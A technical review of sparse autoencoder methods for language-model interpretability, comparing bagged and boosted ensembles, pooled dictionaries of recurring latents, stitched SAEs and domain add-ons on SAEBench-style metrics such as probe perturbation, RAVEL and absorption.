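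A more basic problem is that the test may not measure what it is supposed to. Chanin recommends against using it, for several reasons:

- On artificial data, with ten latents removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.
- With 50 or more removed, SAEs with better dictionaries tended to score worse.
- On Gemma, with ten removed, two of four SAEs scored lower as training went on.

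Boosting's lead is large enough on some pairs that noise is an unlikely explanation, but it is weak evidence that boosting finds better features.

### Why removing latents fails with bagging

Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to datasets without a spurious cue. It trains a separate probe for each of several related classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. It then sets the latents that contribute most to one class to zero and checks every probe. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after removing the latents for class $i$. The score is

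$$S_{TPP}=\operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})-\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})$$

It is high if removing a class's latents damages that class's probe and leaves the others alone. (The formula in *SAEBench* has the opposite sign, although the suite treats higher scores as better.)

| Language model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.016 ± 0.002 | 0.015 ± 0.001 | 0.008 ± 0.000 | 0.019 ± 0.001 |
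| Pythia-160M | 0.264 ± 0.015 | 0.289 ± 0.014 | 0.016 ± 0.001 | 0.270 ± 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.096 ± 0.016 | 0.138 ± 0.010 | 0.016 ± 0.001 | 0.117 ± 0.007 |

Bagging's score is less than half the base SAE's on Pythia-70M, a sixteenth on Pythia-160M and a sixth on Gemma. Boosting scores highest on Pythia-70M, but the expanded SAE scores highest on the two larger models and clearly beats boosting on Gemma.

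Bagging probably collapses because a bagged dictionary holds several copies of many latents. Suppose every concept has one latent in a base SAE, and all eight runs learn the same latents. Removing 20 latents from the base SAE then removes 20 concepts. In the bagged ensemble, the eight copies of a latent get about the same score, so they rank next to each other. Removing 20 latents there removes all eight copies for two concepts and four of the eight for a third. Half of the third concept's contribution stays in the activation, and the other 17 concepts are untouched.

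Real ensembles aren't this repetitive, since around 40% of bagged latents have no close copy in the other runs. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that recur across runs also fire more often, and these probably contribute most to a probe.

Figures from Chanin allow a rough check on Gemma. The public SAE scored 0.069 with 20 latents removed, 0.022 with five and 0.009 with two. If eightfold copying makes removing 20 latents equivalent to removing 2.5, the score should fall to about 0.011, roughly a sixth of 0.069. The bagged ensemble's score is also about a sixth of the base SAE's. On Pythia-160M, the drop is much larger than this calculation predicts.

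Copies also explain why bagging did poorly at removing gender cues on Pythia-70M, as Gadgil and colleagues point out. But copies can't explain why bagging beat the base SAE on all four profession pairs with Pythia-160M, where it scored so low on the perturbation test. Perhaps that model represents gender with only two or three latents, so removing 20 takes out all their copies. Removing each group of copies as a unit would show how much of the problem comes from duplication.

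### RAVEL, cross-entropy and absorption

Ensembles also did well on three other tests, although their high L0 makes the results hard to interpret.

RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, it copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

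The formula for the cross-entropy score, the share of the model's predictive ability that survives reconstruction, is

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{orig}-H_0}$$

Here $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. On Pythia-70M, the base SAE scored 0.982, the expanded SAE 0.985, bagging 0.995 and boosting 0.997. Both ensembles also scored higher than the base and expanded SAEs on the two larger models.

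The absorption test measures how often a latent for words that start with a given letter, such as S, fails to fire because a more specific latent fires instead. A lower rate is better. Gadgil and colleagues ran the test only on Gemma because the smaller models don't represent spelling well enough.

| Gemma 2 2B | Approximate L0 | RAVEL | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE | 950 | 0.736 ± 0.002 | 0.60% ± 0.01% |
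| Expanded SAE | 2,700 | 0.747 ± 0.004 | 0.23% ± 0.07% |
| Boosting | 2,700 | 0.752 ± 0.000 | 0.20% ± 0.10% |
| Naive bagging | 7,600 | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.39% ± 0.02% |

Bagging scores clearly highest on RAVEL, but the ranking closely follows L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 tend to do better on RAVEL and have less absorption, so they recommend comparing methods at several levels of L0. The expanded SAE and the boosted ensemble have about the same L0. Their absorption rates are indistinguishable, and boosting scores only 0.005 higher on RAVEL. Most of the improvement over the base SAE could therefore come from having more active latents.

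The four methods have nearly the same RAVEL scores on the Pythia models, between 0.307 and 0.309 on Pythia-70M and between 0.496 and 0.503 on Pythia-160M. These scores are also hard to interpret because, as Chanin notes, the benchmark's RAVEL data was prepared specifically for Gemma 2 2B.

### Does ensembling help overall?

Gadgil and colleagues conclude that their ensembles match or beat the baselines on most SAEBench metrics. This is true if we count every metric on which either bagging or boosting does well, but with two methods to choose from, some wins would happen by luck. If bagging, boosting and the base SAE were equally good and differed only by noise, the better of the two ensembles would still beat the base SAE two times out of three.

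Counting each method separately is fairer. This table shows how often each has a better published mean than the base SAE, regardless of whether the intervals overlap:

| Test | Comparisons | Naive bagging better | Boosting better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with one latent | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Detection with five latents | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
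| RAVEL | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cross-entropy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Boosting is a safer choice than bagging, which does very well on one task but poorly on several others. Boosting rarely does much worse than a base SAE, and it does better on most tests other than detection with one latent. Its advantage over the expanded SAE is smaller. On the two larger models, boosting has higher means for six of eight profession pairs but lower perturbation scores for both models.

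All these comparisons are between SAEs, which may not be the best tools for these tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could identify spurious correlations about as well. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks. Ensembles should therefore mainly interest people who want latents they can inspect.

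Gadgil and colleagues advise choosing the ensemble to suit the task. Bagging can fail when a task uses several latents, because the latents may be copies of each other, and boosting can fail to detect broad concepts, because its latents may be too narrow. The results mostly support this advice, but the problem with bagging seems fixable. Merging the copies before selecting latents would stop the 20 latents chosen for removal from being mostly repeats, and would keep the wider choice that helps bagging find a good detector.

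## Building one dictionary from latents that recur across runs

Gerasimov and colleagues pool the latents of many SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and then keep the latents that recur in the most runs. On GPT-2, the new dictionary reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary SAE of the same size, and more of its latents also appear in other runs. But tuning the new SAE undoes some of this gain, and selecting by recurrence may discard structure that every run captures but divides among latents differently.

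### How often a latent reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, $k=64$ and a billion tokens of web text. Every run received the tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They then took one run as an anchor and checked each of its latents against the other $N=95$ runs:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_j\,\big\langle \mathbf f_i^{(0)},\mathbf f_j^{(s)}\big\rangle\ge 0.7\Big]$$

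The bracket equals 1 if run $s$ contains a latent whose cosine similarity to latent $i$ is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the latent's reappearance probability, the chance that a new run would contain a match. With 95 comparisons, the standard error is at most about 0.05.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. (A second table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, possibly from fewer runs.) The distribution peaks at both ends, but 38% of latents lie in between. These must have reappeared in roughly 60% of the other runs on average to produce the overall mean.

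The share of unstable latents was very different in other models and layers. At the same dictionary size, only 1.3% of latents were unstable on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 22% on layer 4 of GPT-2. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents, 47% were unstable. Pooling therefore has much more instability to remove in some settings than in others.

The unstable latents on GPT-2 mostly respond to spelling. Among latents with good automated explanations, the word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. After reading 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into stable and unstable groups with 88% accuracy.

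Measuring recurrence also reveals a failure that automated interpretability scores miss. On the GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed even though detection scores could still be high. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check" in their ICML abstract.

### What the stable latents contribute

Dropping the unstable latents would be a bad idea if the reconstruction depended on them. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues set the coefficients of randomly chosen stable or unstable latents to zero and measured how much variance the remaining reconstruction explained. They also put this reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the next-token loss. They masked four times as many latents in the unstable condition as in the stable one because unstable latents fire less often.

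Masking unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Masking a quarter as many stable latents worsened both measures much more. Firing rates can't explain the difference, since by the published averages the unstable group fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group. Stable latents tend to have larger coefficients when they fire, which partly explains their larger effect.

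Both measures average over all tokens, however, so a latent for a rare concept would barely affect either. The experiment shows that unstable latents contribute little to the average reconstruction, but they might still be useful to someone looking for a rare concept.

### From a pool of latents to a new SAE

The construction has four steps:

1. Go through the latents of the source SAEs run by run. Add a latent to the pool only if its similarity to every latent already there is below 0.7.
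2. Estimate each pooled latent's reappearance probability from the source runs.
3. Keep the 16,384 latents with the highest estimates and use them to initialise a new SAE.
4. Train this SAE on about 2 million tokens, which is 0.2% of the training that each source SAE received.

The pool keeps only one copy of each latent, unlike the joined dictionaries of Gadgil and colleagues. That copy is the first one found rather than an average, so the exact directions depend on the order of the runs.

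A pool can supply better latents than any one run because it includes moderately common latents from all of them. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.5 appears in only half the runs, so the pool holds about twice as many such latents as a single SAE.

Pooling runs can raise the share of stable latents only slightly. An SAE in this experiment has about 8,550 stable latents, each present in at least 95% of runs, so all the runs together can contain only about 9,000 different ones. A dictionary of 16,384 latents therefore can't be much more than 55% stable, compared with 52% for a single run, and the rest must be latents that recur in only some runs. (This calculation assumes that matching latents form clean groups, which a similarity threshold does not guarantee.) The published results are consistent with this, with a lowest reappearance probability of around 0.3 among the selected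 latents in the example shown. Pooling mainly replaces latents that almost never recur with latents that sometimes do. A dictionary made only of stable latents would have to be about half the size, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not report building one.

### How well the pooled dictionary works

After tuning, the new SAE had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one. For comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from the least recurrent latents in the pool and from a random draw. The least recurrent latents did worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. The random draw came close to the best result, so high explained variance is weak evidence for selecting latents by recurrence, although recurrence does matter for the other goal, stability.

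The share of unstable latents in the new dictionary fell as the number of source runs grew, and a modest number of runs was enough to remove most of them. The results for the smallest pools of runs are probably too optimistic, because selecting the highest estimates favours latents that scored well by chance. With four source runs, each estimate rests on three comparisons, so a latent with a true probability of 0.5 of recurring in another run has a one in eight chance of a perfect score. Checking the selected latents against runs not used in the selection would correct for this.

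Gerasimov and colleagues also ran four tests from SAEBench:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The better interpretability score is expected, because stable latents already had higher detection scores. The other differences are harder to judge without confidence intervals. The gain in concept detection is about twice the standard deviation that Chanin measured on Gemma when he changed only the evaluation seed.

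The perturbation score is 16% lower than the ordinary SAE's, a far smaller drop than naive bagging's in the same test. The experiments used different models and SAEs, but the contrast supports the idea that duplicate latents caused naive bagging's large drop.

These experiments don't repeat the whole procedure, so they don't show whether two pooled dictionaries, each built from separately trained source SAEs, would agree better than two ordinary SAEs do. Splitting the 96 existing runs into two groups of 48 and building a pooled dictionary from each could test this without training any new source SAEs.

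### Why tuning makes some latents less stable

Before tuning, every latent in the pooled dictionary had a reappearance probability well above zero. After tuning, some had moved towards directions that other runs rarely learn. This is presumably because the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and has no term that keeps latents where they started, so training will move a latent towards a rarely learned direction if that reduces the error.

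Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction and aren't just random artifacts. It also means the pooled dictionary isn't a point where training would settle. Even after tuning, it had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary TopK SAE with similar explained variance. But 2 million tokens is very little training, and a longer run might bring more unstable latents back. Freezing the decoder and tuning only the encoder would prevent the drift, but would probably make reconstruction somewhat worse.

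### Reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs lie in much the same part of activation space, even though their individual directions don't match.

They measured how many dimensions a set of latents occupies by its effective rank. Put the decoder directions into a matrix, compute its singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, and divide each by their sum to get shares $q_1,q_2,\dots$. Then

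$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k\log q_k\Big)$$

If $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and about 620 for stable ones (calculated from the published ratios).

The main singular directions of one run's unstable latents captured nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as that other run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from one run's decoder directions worked almost as well on another run.

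"Low-dimensional" is relative here, since a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of any set of directions in a 768-dimensional space. So some overlap between subspaces this large is expected by chance. The close agreement is more meaningful for small numbers of singular directions, where chance overlap is low.

### The synthetic model

The toy dataset with 20 features in a shared plane was meant to show how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues built its dictionary from two blocks:

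$$\mathbf W=\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf D\\ \mathbf U\mathbf V\end{bmatrix}$$

The rows of $\mathbf D$ are 80 features that point in general directions in a 32-dimensional space. Each of the 20 rows of $\mathbf U\mathbf V$ is a linear combination of the two rows of $\mathbf V$, so these 20 features all lie in one plane. Each artificial activation is the sum of eight features.

Each run can settle on differently rotated directions within the plane, but rotation alone can't explain why latents for those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees, so a random direction in a plane matches a given one 25% of the time. If a run had 20 randomly turned latents in that plane, at least one would match more than 99% of the time. The latents must therefore also have mixed in directions from outside the plane.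 In a larger subspace, rotation alone is enough to prevent matches, because two random directions in ten dimensions reach a similarity of 0.7 less than 1% of the time. Rotation may therefore explain failed matches in real SAEs better than in the toy example.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 features another way. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, and added that latent's contribution back to the residual. The result would be the missing feature if the SAE had reconstructed everything else correctly. They then clustered these vectors and used the cluster centres as new directions, which brought the dictionary closer to the true features. The method requires knowing the number of features in advance, and explained variance did not improve when they froze the new directions and retrained the encoder.

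This is a problem for any method that votes on individual latents. Suppose the latents from ten runs all cover the same subspace but point in different directions in each run. Each direction then gets one vote out of ten, so the selection rejects them all, even though every run found the subspace. The masking experiments suggest that the average loss would be small. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the synthetic model shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

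Lim and colleagues found evidence on Pythia-70m against the opposite error, in which a latent in a crowded part of the dictionary passes the 0.7 threshold only because it is close to a neighbour of its true counterpart. The activations of matched latents agreed best in the most crowded tenth, with a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

### Similar directions can have different effects

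Even correctly matched latents might affect the network's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image encoders. Li removed one latent's contribution at one layer and recorded how the network's output changed, then did the same with the latent's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. The share of pairs that passed ranged from 12% to 70% across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

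A similar error at the layer itself has a simple formula:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the two latents' coefficients across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest at $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-c^2\rho^2$, so it can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51, even if they fire on exactly the same tokens.

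By this standard, the usual threshold for reappearance is far too loose to show that two latents are interchangeable. Li found that a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71 predicted the outcome well. These SAEs used ReLU and worked on images, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models, though the formula does. A pooled dictionary for editing a model's behaviour would need a stricter match than 0.7.

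### Stability without pooling

Training many source SAEs is expensive, so pooling has to compete with methods that make a single run more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE types on the same GPT-2 layer and with the same dictionary size:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
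| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Both it and the ReLU SAE are more stable but reconstruct less accurately. JumpReLU is a stronger alternative to pooling and needs only one training run. With 93 active latents, it matches the explained variance of TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

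Other single-run methods also have drawbacks. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes whitening, which rescales activations so that every direction has equal variance. Gerasimov and colleagues found that moving the loss towards whitening reduced instability but considerably worsened explained variance. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a penalty on large weights raised the strictly shared portion of live latents from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of latents died. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600 (calculated from the live counts at $k=40$). Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow negative coefficients and penalise overlap between latents that are likely to fire together. On Pythia-160M, this raised the mean matched similarity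 from 0.813 to 0.858, but it also raised the squared error from 0.166 to 0.179. Their variant with a more powerful encoder had the lowest error, 0.148, but was less stable than plain TopK. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation. They reached a mean similarity of 0.84 across four language and vision models, with about the same reconstruction quality as ordinary SAEs, but training takes more computation, and the best existing method's similarity was only 1.9% lower.

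Recurrence may also be predictable from a single run. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from one run, including how crowded a latent's surroundings are and how strongly it fires. Given one latent that recurred in both of two other runs and one that recurred in neither, the classifier ranked the recurring one higher 87% of the time. A classifier trained on Pythia-70m scored 77% on the same test with GPT-2, after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to the new model. Such a classifier could filter an existing SAE with little compute, but unlike a pool, it can't supply better latents to replace the ones it removes.

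Two further methods build agreement into the training. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains SAEs in parallel and pushes them towards shared features, so their agreement is not independent evidence that a feature is real. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs in sequence on Gemma 2 2B. After each run, they keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for a fixed share of the SAE's influence on next-token loss. They carry only those latents' encoder vectors into the next run and reinitialise everything else. After seven rounds, 197 latents out of about 65,000 formed a core that the procedure had selected repeatedly. The core's persistence is also partly a result of the method, since each run starts with the encoder vectors selected in the previous one.

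### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Pooling keeps the latents that several runs have in common, whereas stitching adds latents that an existing dictionary lacks. Bussmann and Leask developed stitching in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* to find out what a larger SAE learns that a smaller one does not.

The insertion experiment behind the 0.7 threshold used GPT-2 SAEs of 768 and 1,536 latents. Bussmann and Leask called the larger SAE's latents novel if their closest match in the smaller one had a similarity of at most 0.7, and called the others reconstruction latents. The two groups had these effects on the smaller SAE's error:

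| Latents from the larger SAE | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%.

The change of seed, as opposed to the change of size, may explain some of the novel latents but seems unlikely to explain most of them. About 43% of the larger SAE's latents were novel, compared with the 6% that had no match between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size.

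Leask and colleagues swap reconstruction latents instead of just adding them. They link every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose similarity exceeds the threshold. The links divide the latents into connected groups, and within each group the larger SAE's latents replace the smaller SAE's. For example, if a general latent for weekdays is linked to separate latents for Monday and Tuesday, the specific latents replace the general one. Adding novel latents raises L0, while swapping lowers it on average. Together, the two operations turn the smaller SAE into the larger one step by step.

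Bussmann and Leask also used stitching to build new dictionaries, which they called Frankenstein SAEs. They began with the 768-latent SAE and went through successively larger ones, adding each latent whose similarity to every latent already in the dictionary was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens. Without retraining, performance got worse as they added latents from many SAEs, because partly similar latents fired together and overshot the activation. A stitched SAE with about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one with 98,304.

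A stitched SAE with around 10,500 latents had an L0 (the average number of active latents) of 110, compared with about 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288 latents. The ensembles of Gadgil and colleagues have the same problem, and Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that it makes a fair comparison hard. They argue that the latents should stay interpretable because each keeps its original encoder direction, but they did not test the stitched SAEs on downstream tasks.

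Stitching would also keep orphan latents, whereas pooling would drop them. Someone stitching together several SAEs of the same size would add every latent that the earlier runs lacked, even if no later run found it again.

SAEs of different sizes are still useful for selecting latents, because a latent can recur across seeds without being a basic unit. A sparsity penalty encourages large SAEs to merge concepts that often occur together. For example, an SAE may learn one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square", and every run might learn the same merged latent. Leask and colleagues tested for such mergers by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

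*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tests whether latents recur across both seeds and dictionary sizes. In its smallest Gemini SAEs, with 512 latents, 92% of latents had a match in another run of the same size, but only 59% had a match in every larger dictionary. At 32,768 latents, the figures were 54% and 48%. Using another seed changed the share matched in every larger dictionary by at most two percentage points, so that share seems fairly reproducible for these SAEs. Requiring both kinds of recurrence would give a smaller pool than the one Gerasimov and colleagues built, and would exclude latents that depend on one particular dictionary size.

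## Adding a residual autoencoder for a new text domain

An SAE trained on general web text often lacks latents for concepts that are rare there but common in specialised text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, fill these gaps with SAE Boost, which freezes the existing SAE and trains a small second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct in chemistry texts, United Nations debates or Russian. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token, and removes between a sixth and a half of the first one's remaining error. But adding the same number of latents in a more ordinary way works nearly as well.

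### Two encoders that read the same activation

In the boosted ensembles of Gadgil and colleagues, the residual is both the input and the target of each later SAE. In SAE Boost it is only the target. Let $\hat{\mathbf a}$ be the frozen SAE's reconstruction of the activation $\mathbf a$, and let $\mathbf e=\mathbf a-\hat{\mathbf a}$ be the residual. The add-on computes

$$\hat{\mathbf e}=\mathbf W_{dec}^{new}\,h(\mathbf W_{enc}^{new}\mathbf a+\mathbf b_{enc}^{new})$$

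and training minimises $\lVert\mathbf e-\hat{\mathbf e}\rVert_2^2$ plus the usual sparsity penalty. As both encoders read $\mathbf a$, neither has to wait for the other. As with bagged ReLU SAEs, the two can be stacked into one wider SAE, here with 1,024 extra latents. Koriagin and colleagues train with BatchTopK, which doesn't allow this, but switch to JumpReLU afterwards, with thresholds estimated from the training data.

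The add-on has no decoder bias, so it outputs zero when none of its latents fires. A bias would shift every reconstruction, including those of general text.

One disadvantage of reading the full activation is that the add-on's encoder has to detect a missing feature amid everything the first SAE already reconstructs, whereas a boosted encoder receives only what is left. However, the add-on's encoder can use the reconstructed part as context. Koriagin and colleagues did not compare the two designs, so it isn't clear which works better.

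### Results on specialised and general text

For Qwen 2.5 7B, Koriagin and colleagues trained the original SAE themselves on educational web pages. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used a public SAE from the Llama Scope collection. Both SAEs reconstruct the residual stream at layer 24. Each add-on was then trained on a billion tokens from one domain. The last column is a calculation:

| Language model and text | Explained variance | Next-token loss | Share of error removed |
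|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 34% |
| Qwen, Russian | 0.455 → 0.725 | 4.716 → 2.060 | 50% |
| Qwen, UN debates | 0.693 → 0.774 | 2.464 → 2.279 | 26% |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.551 → 0.702 | 1.208 → 0.995 | 34% |
| Llama, Russian | 0.657 → 0.713 | 2.538 → 2.411 | 16% |
| Llama, UN debates | 0.668 → 0.756 | 2.350 → 2.240 | 27% |

In every case, L0 rose by five. The largest gain came where the original SAE was worst. Qwen's SAE had an explained variance of 0.72 on general text but only 0.46 on Russian, and the add-on closed that gap. Llama's SAE was already almost as good on Russian as on general text (0.657 against 0.672), so it had less room to improve. The pattern held for six more languages with Qwen. Japanese started lowest, at 0.348, and rose to 0.695, while the other five ended between 0.733 and 0.748.

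Missing concepts may not explain all of the improvement. On UN debates, Qwen's SAE started only slightly below its general level and ended well above it. Debates are narrower than the web as a whole, so any latents devoted to them might help, even if the original dictionary was not particularly short of concepts for them.

On general text, adding any one of the three add-ons changed explained variance and next-token loss by less than 1% for both models. L0 rose by at most one, so the new latents rarely fire outside their domain. But add-ons trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became minimal only after about 200 million tokens. Freezing the original SAE isn't enough to protect its reconstructions, because any new latent that fires on general text changes the combined output.

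### Is the residual needed?

Koriagin and colleagues also tried three other ways to adapt the Qwen SAE, each with the same billion tokens:

- Direct extension adds 1,024 latents to the dictionary and trains only those.
- Their version of stitching fine-tunes the whole SAE, then copies the 1,024 latents that changed most into the original.
- Full fine-tuning continues to train every latent on the new domain.

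The table gives explained variance, with L0 in brackets. The last column shows the range on general text after adaptation to each of the three domains.

| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.693 (56) | 0.571 (47) | 0.455 (57) | 0.719 |
| SAE Boost | 0.774 (61) | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) | 0.719 |
| Direct extension | 0.774 (64) | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) | 0.708–0.716 |
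| Stitching | 0.703 (57) | 0.590 (49) | 0.505 (60) | 0.702–0.719 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 (50) | 0.837 (50) | 0.829 (50) | 0.448–0.517 |

Direct extension with random initial weights ties with SAE Boost on UN debates and beats it on the other two domains, though with more active latents each time. Starting the new latents as copies of the most active old ones instead gave 0.770 on UN debates. The UN comparison can be adjusted for the difference in active latents, because Koriagin and colleagues also trained UN add-ons with higher values of $k$. With $k=10$, SAE Boost reached 0.781 at an L0 of 66. Interpolating between the results for $k=5$ and $k=10$ gives about 0.778 at an L0 of 64, which would put SAE Boost ahead by 0.004. There is no such series for chemistry or Russian.

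The close results make sense, because the two methods have nearly the same objective. If the old latents are frozen and contribute $\hat{\mathbf a}$, the new latents in a directly extended SAE minimise

$$\lVert\mathbf a-(\hat{\mathbf a}+\hat{\mathbf e})\rVert_2^2=\lVert\mathbf e-\hat{\mathbf e}\rVert_2^2$$

which is SAE Boost's reconstruction loss. They learn the residual whether or not anyone calls it the target. The main difference is probably how each method selects active latents. SAE Boost gives the new ones their own budget of five. If old and new latents share one budget, a new latent can displace an old one and change $\hat{\mathbf a}$ itself. That would fit Koriagin and colleagues' own explanation for the slightly lower scores on general text, which is that new latents compete with old ones.

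Stitching performs poorly here, but this is weak evidence about stitching SAEs of different sizes. In this version, the added latents come from a fine-tuned copy of the same SAE, and many of them began as latents for general text.

Full fine-tuning is far better within each domain but badly degrades the SAE on everything else. On general text, it also raises L0 from 50 to between 66 and 95. That loss may not matter to someone who studies only one domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on medical text alone, and these explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. A residual autoencoder is more useful to someone who already has labels for the old latents and wants to keep them.

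### Three add-ons at once

Add-ons for different domains can be summed, since each one corrects the same frozen SAE. With all three attached to the Qwen SAE, explained variance was 0.770 on UN debates, 0.711 on chemistry and 0.714 on Russian, at most 0.011 lower than with a single add-on. On general text it was between 0.712 and 0.715. Direct extension for all three domains gave similar explained variance but needed more active latents (on Russian, 81 compared with 66).

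These add-ons train separately, unlike the SAEs in a boosted ensemble, so two of them can learn the same correction. Suppose the residual contains a feature with strength 1 and each of two add-ons supplies 0.9 of it. One add-on alone would leave a squared error of 0.01, but both together supply 1.8 and leave an error of 0.64. Chemistry, Russian and UN debates have little in common, so they are an easy test of combining add-ons. Related languages are next to each other in a plot of the latents' directions, so add-ons for languages such as Italian and Portuguese would be more likely to learn the same correction.

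### How new and how repeatable are the latents?

Koriagin and colleagues compared each new UN latent with its nearest neighbour in the original dictionary. SAE Boost's latents had lower similarities than those from direct extension or stitching, which suggests that they duplicate less of the original dictionary. In chemistry, the original latents closest to a new latent for hydrogen chemistry responded to personal relationships, applications of compounds and synthetic processes. This was one of five examples selected for display. As with boosted ensembles, a latent's direction can be new without being meaningful.

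The interpretability scores are better evidence. The 1,024 chemistry latents averaged 0.75 in detection scoring, compared with 0.67 for a random sample of 1,024 old latents. However, the chemistry latents were scored on chemistry texts and the old ones on web pages, so part of the difference may come from the text.

Koriagin and colleagues did not study stability across seeds, and they report no repeated runs. There is some reason to hope that add-ons are stable, because overlap between runs tends to be higher in small dictionaries with few active latents, and an add-on has both properties. Its average latent fires on about 0.49% of tokens in its domain (5 active latents out of 1,024), close to the rate that Gerasimov and colleagues measured for stable latents on GPT-2. Two teams that start from the same public SAE would also have the same residual to learn, unlike two boosted ensembles whose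 first SAEs differ. But if the original SAE came from another seed, its errors would be different, and the add-on might be too. Training several add-ons for one frozen SAE, and then for a second SAE with a different seed, would separate the effect of the add-on's seed from that of the original SAE's seed.

### What an SAE's residual contains

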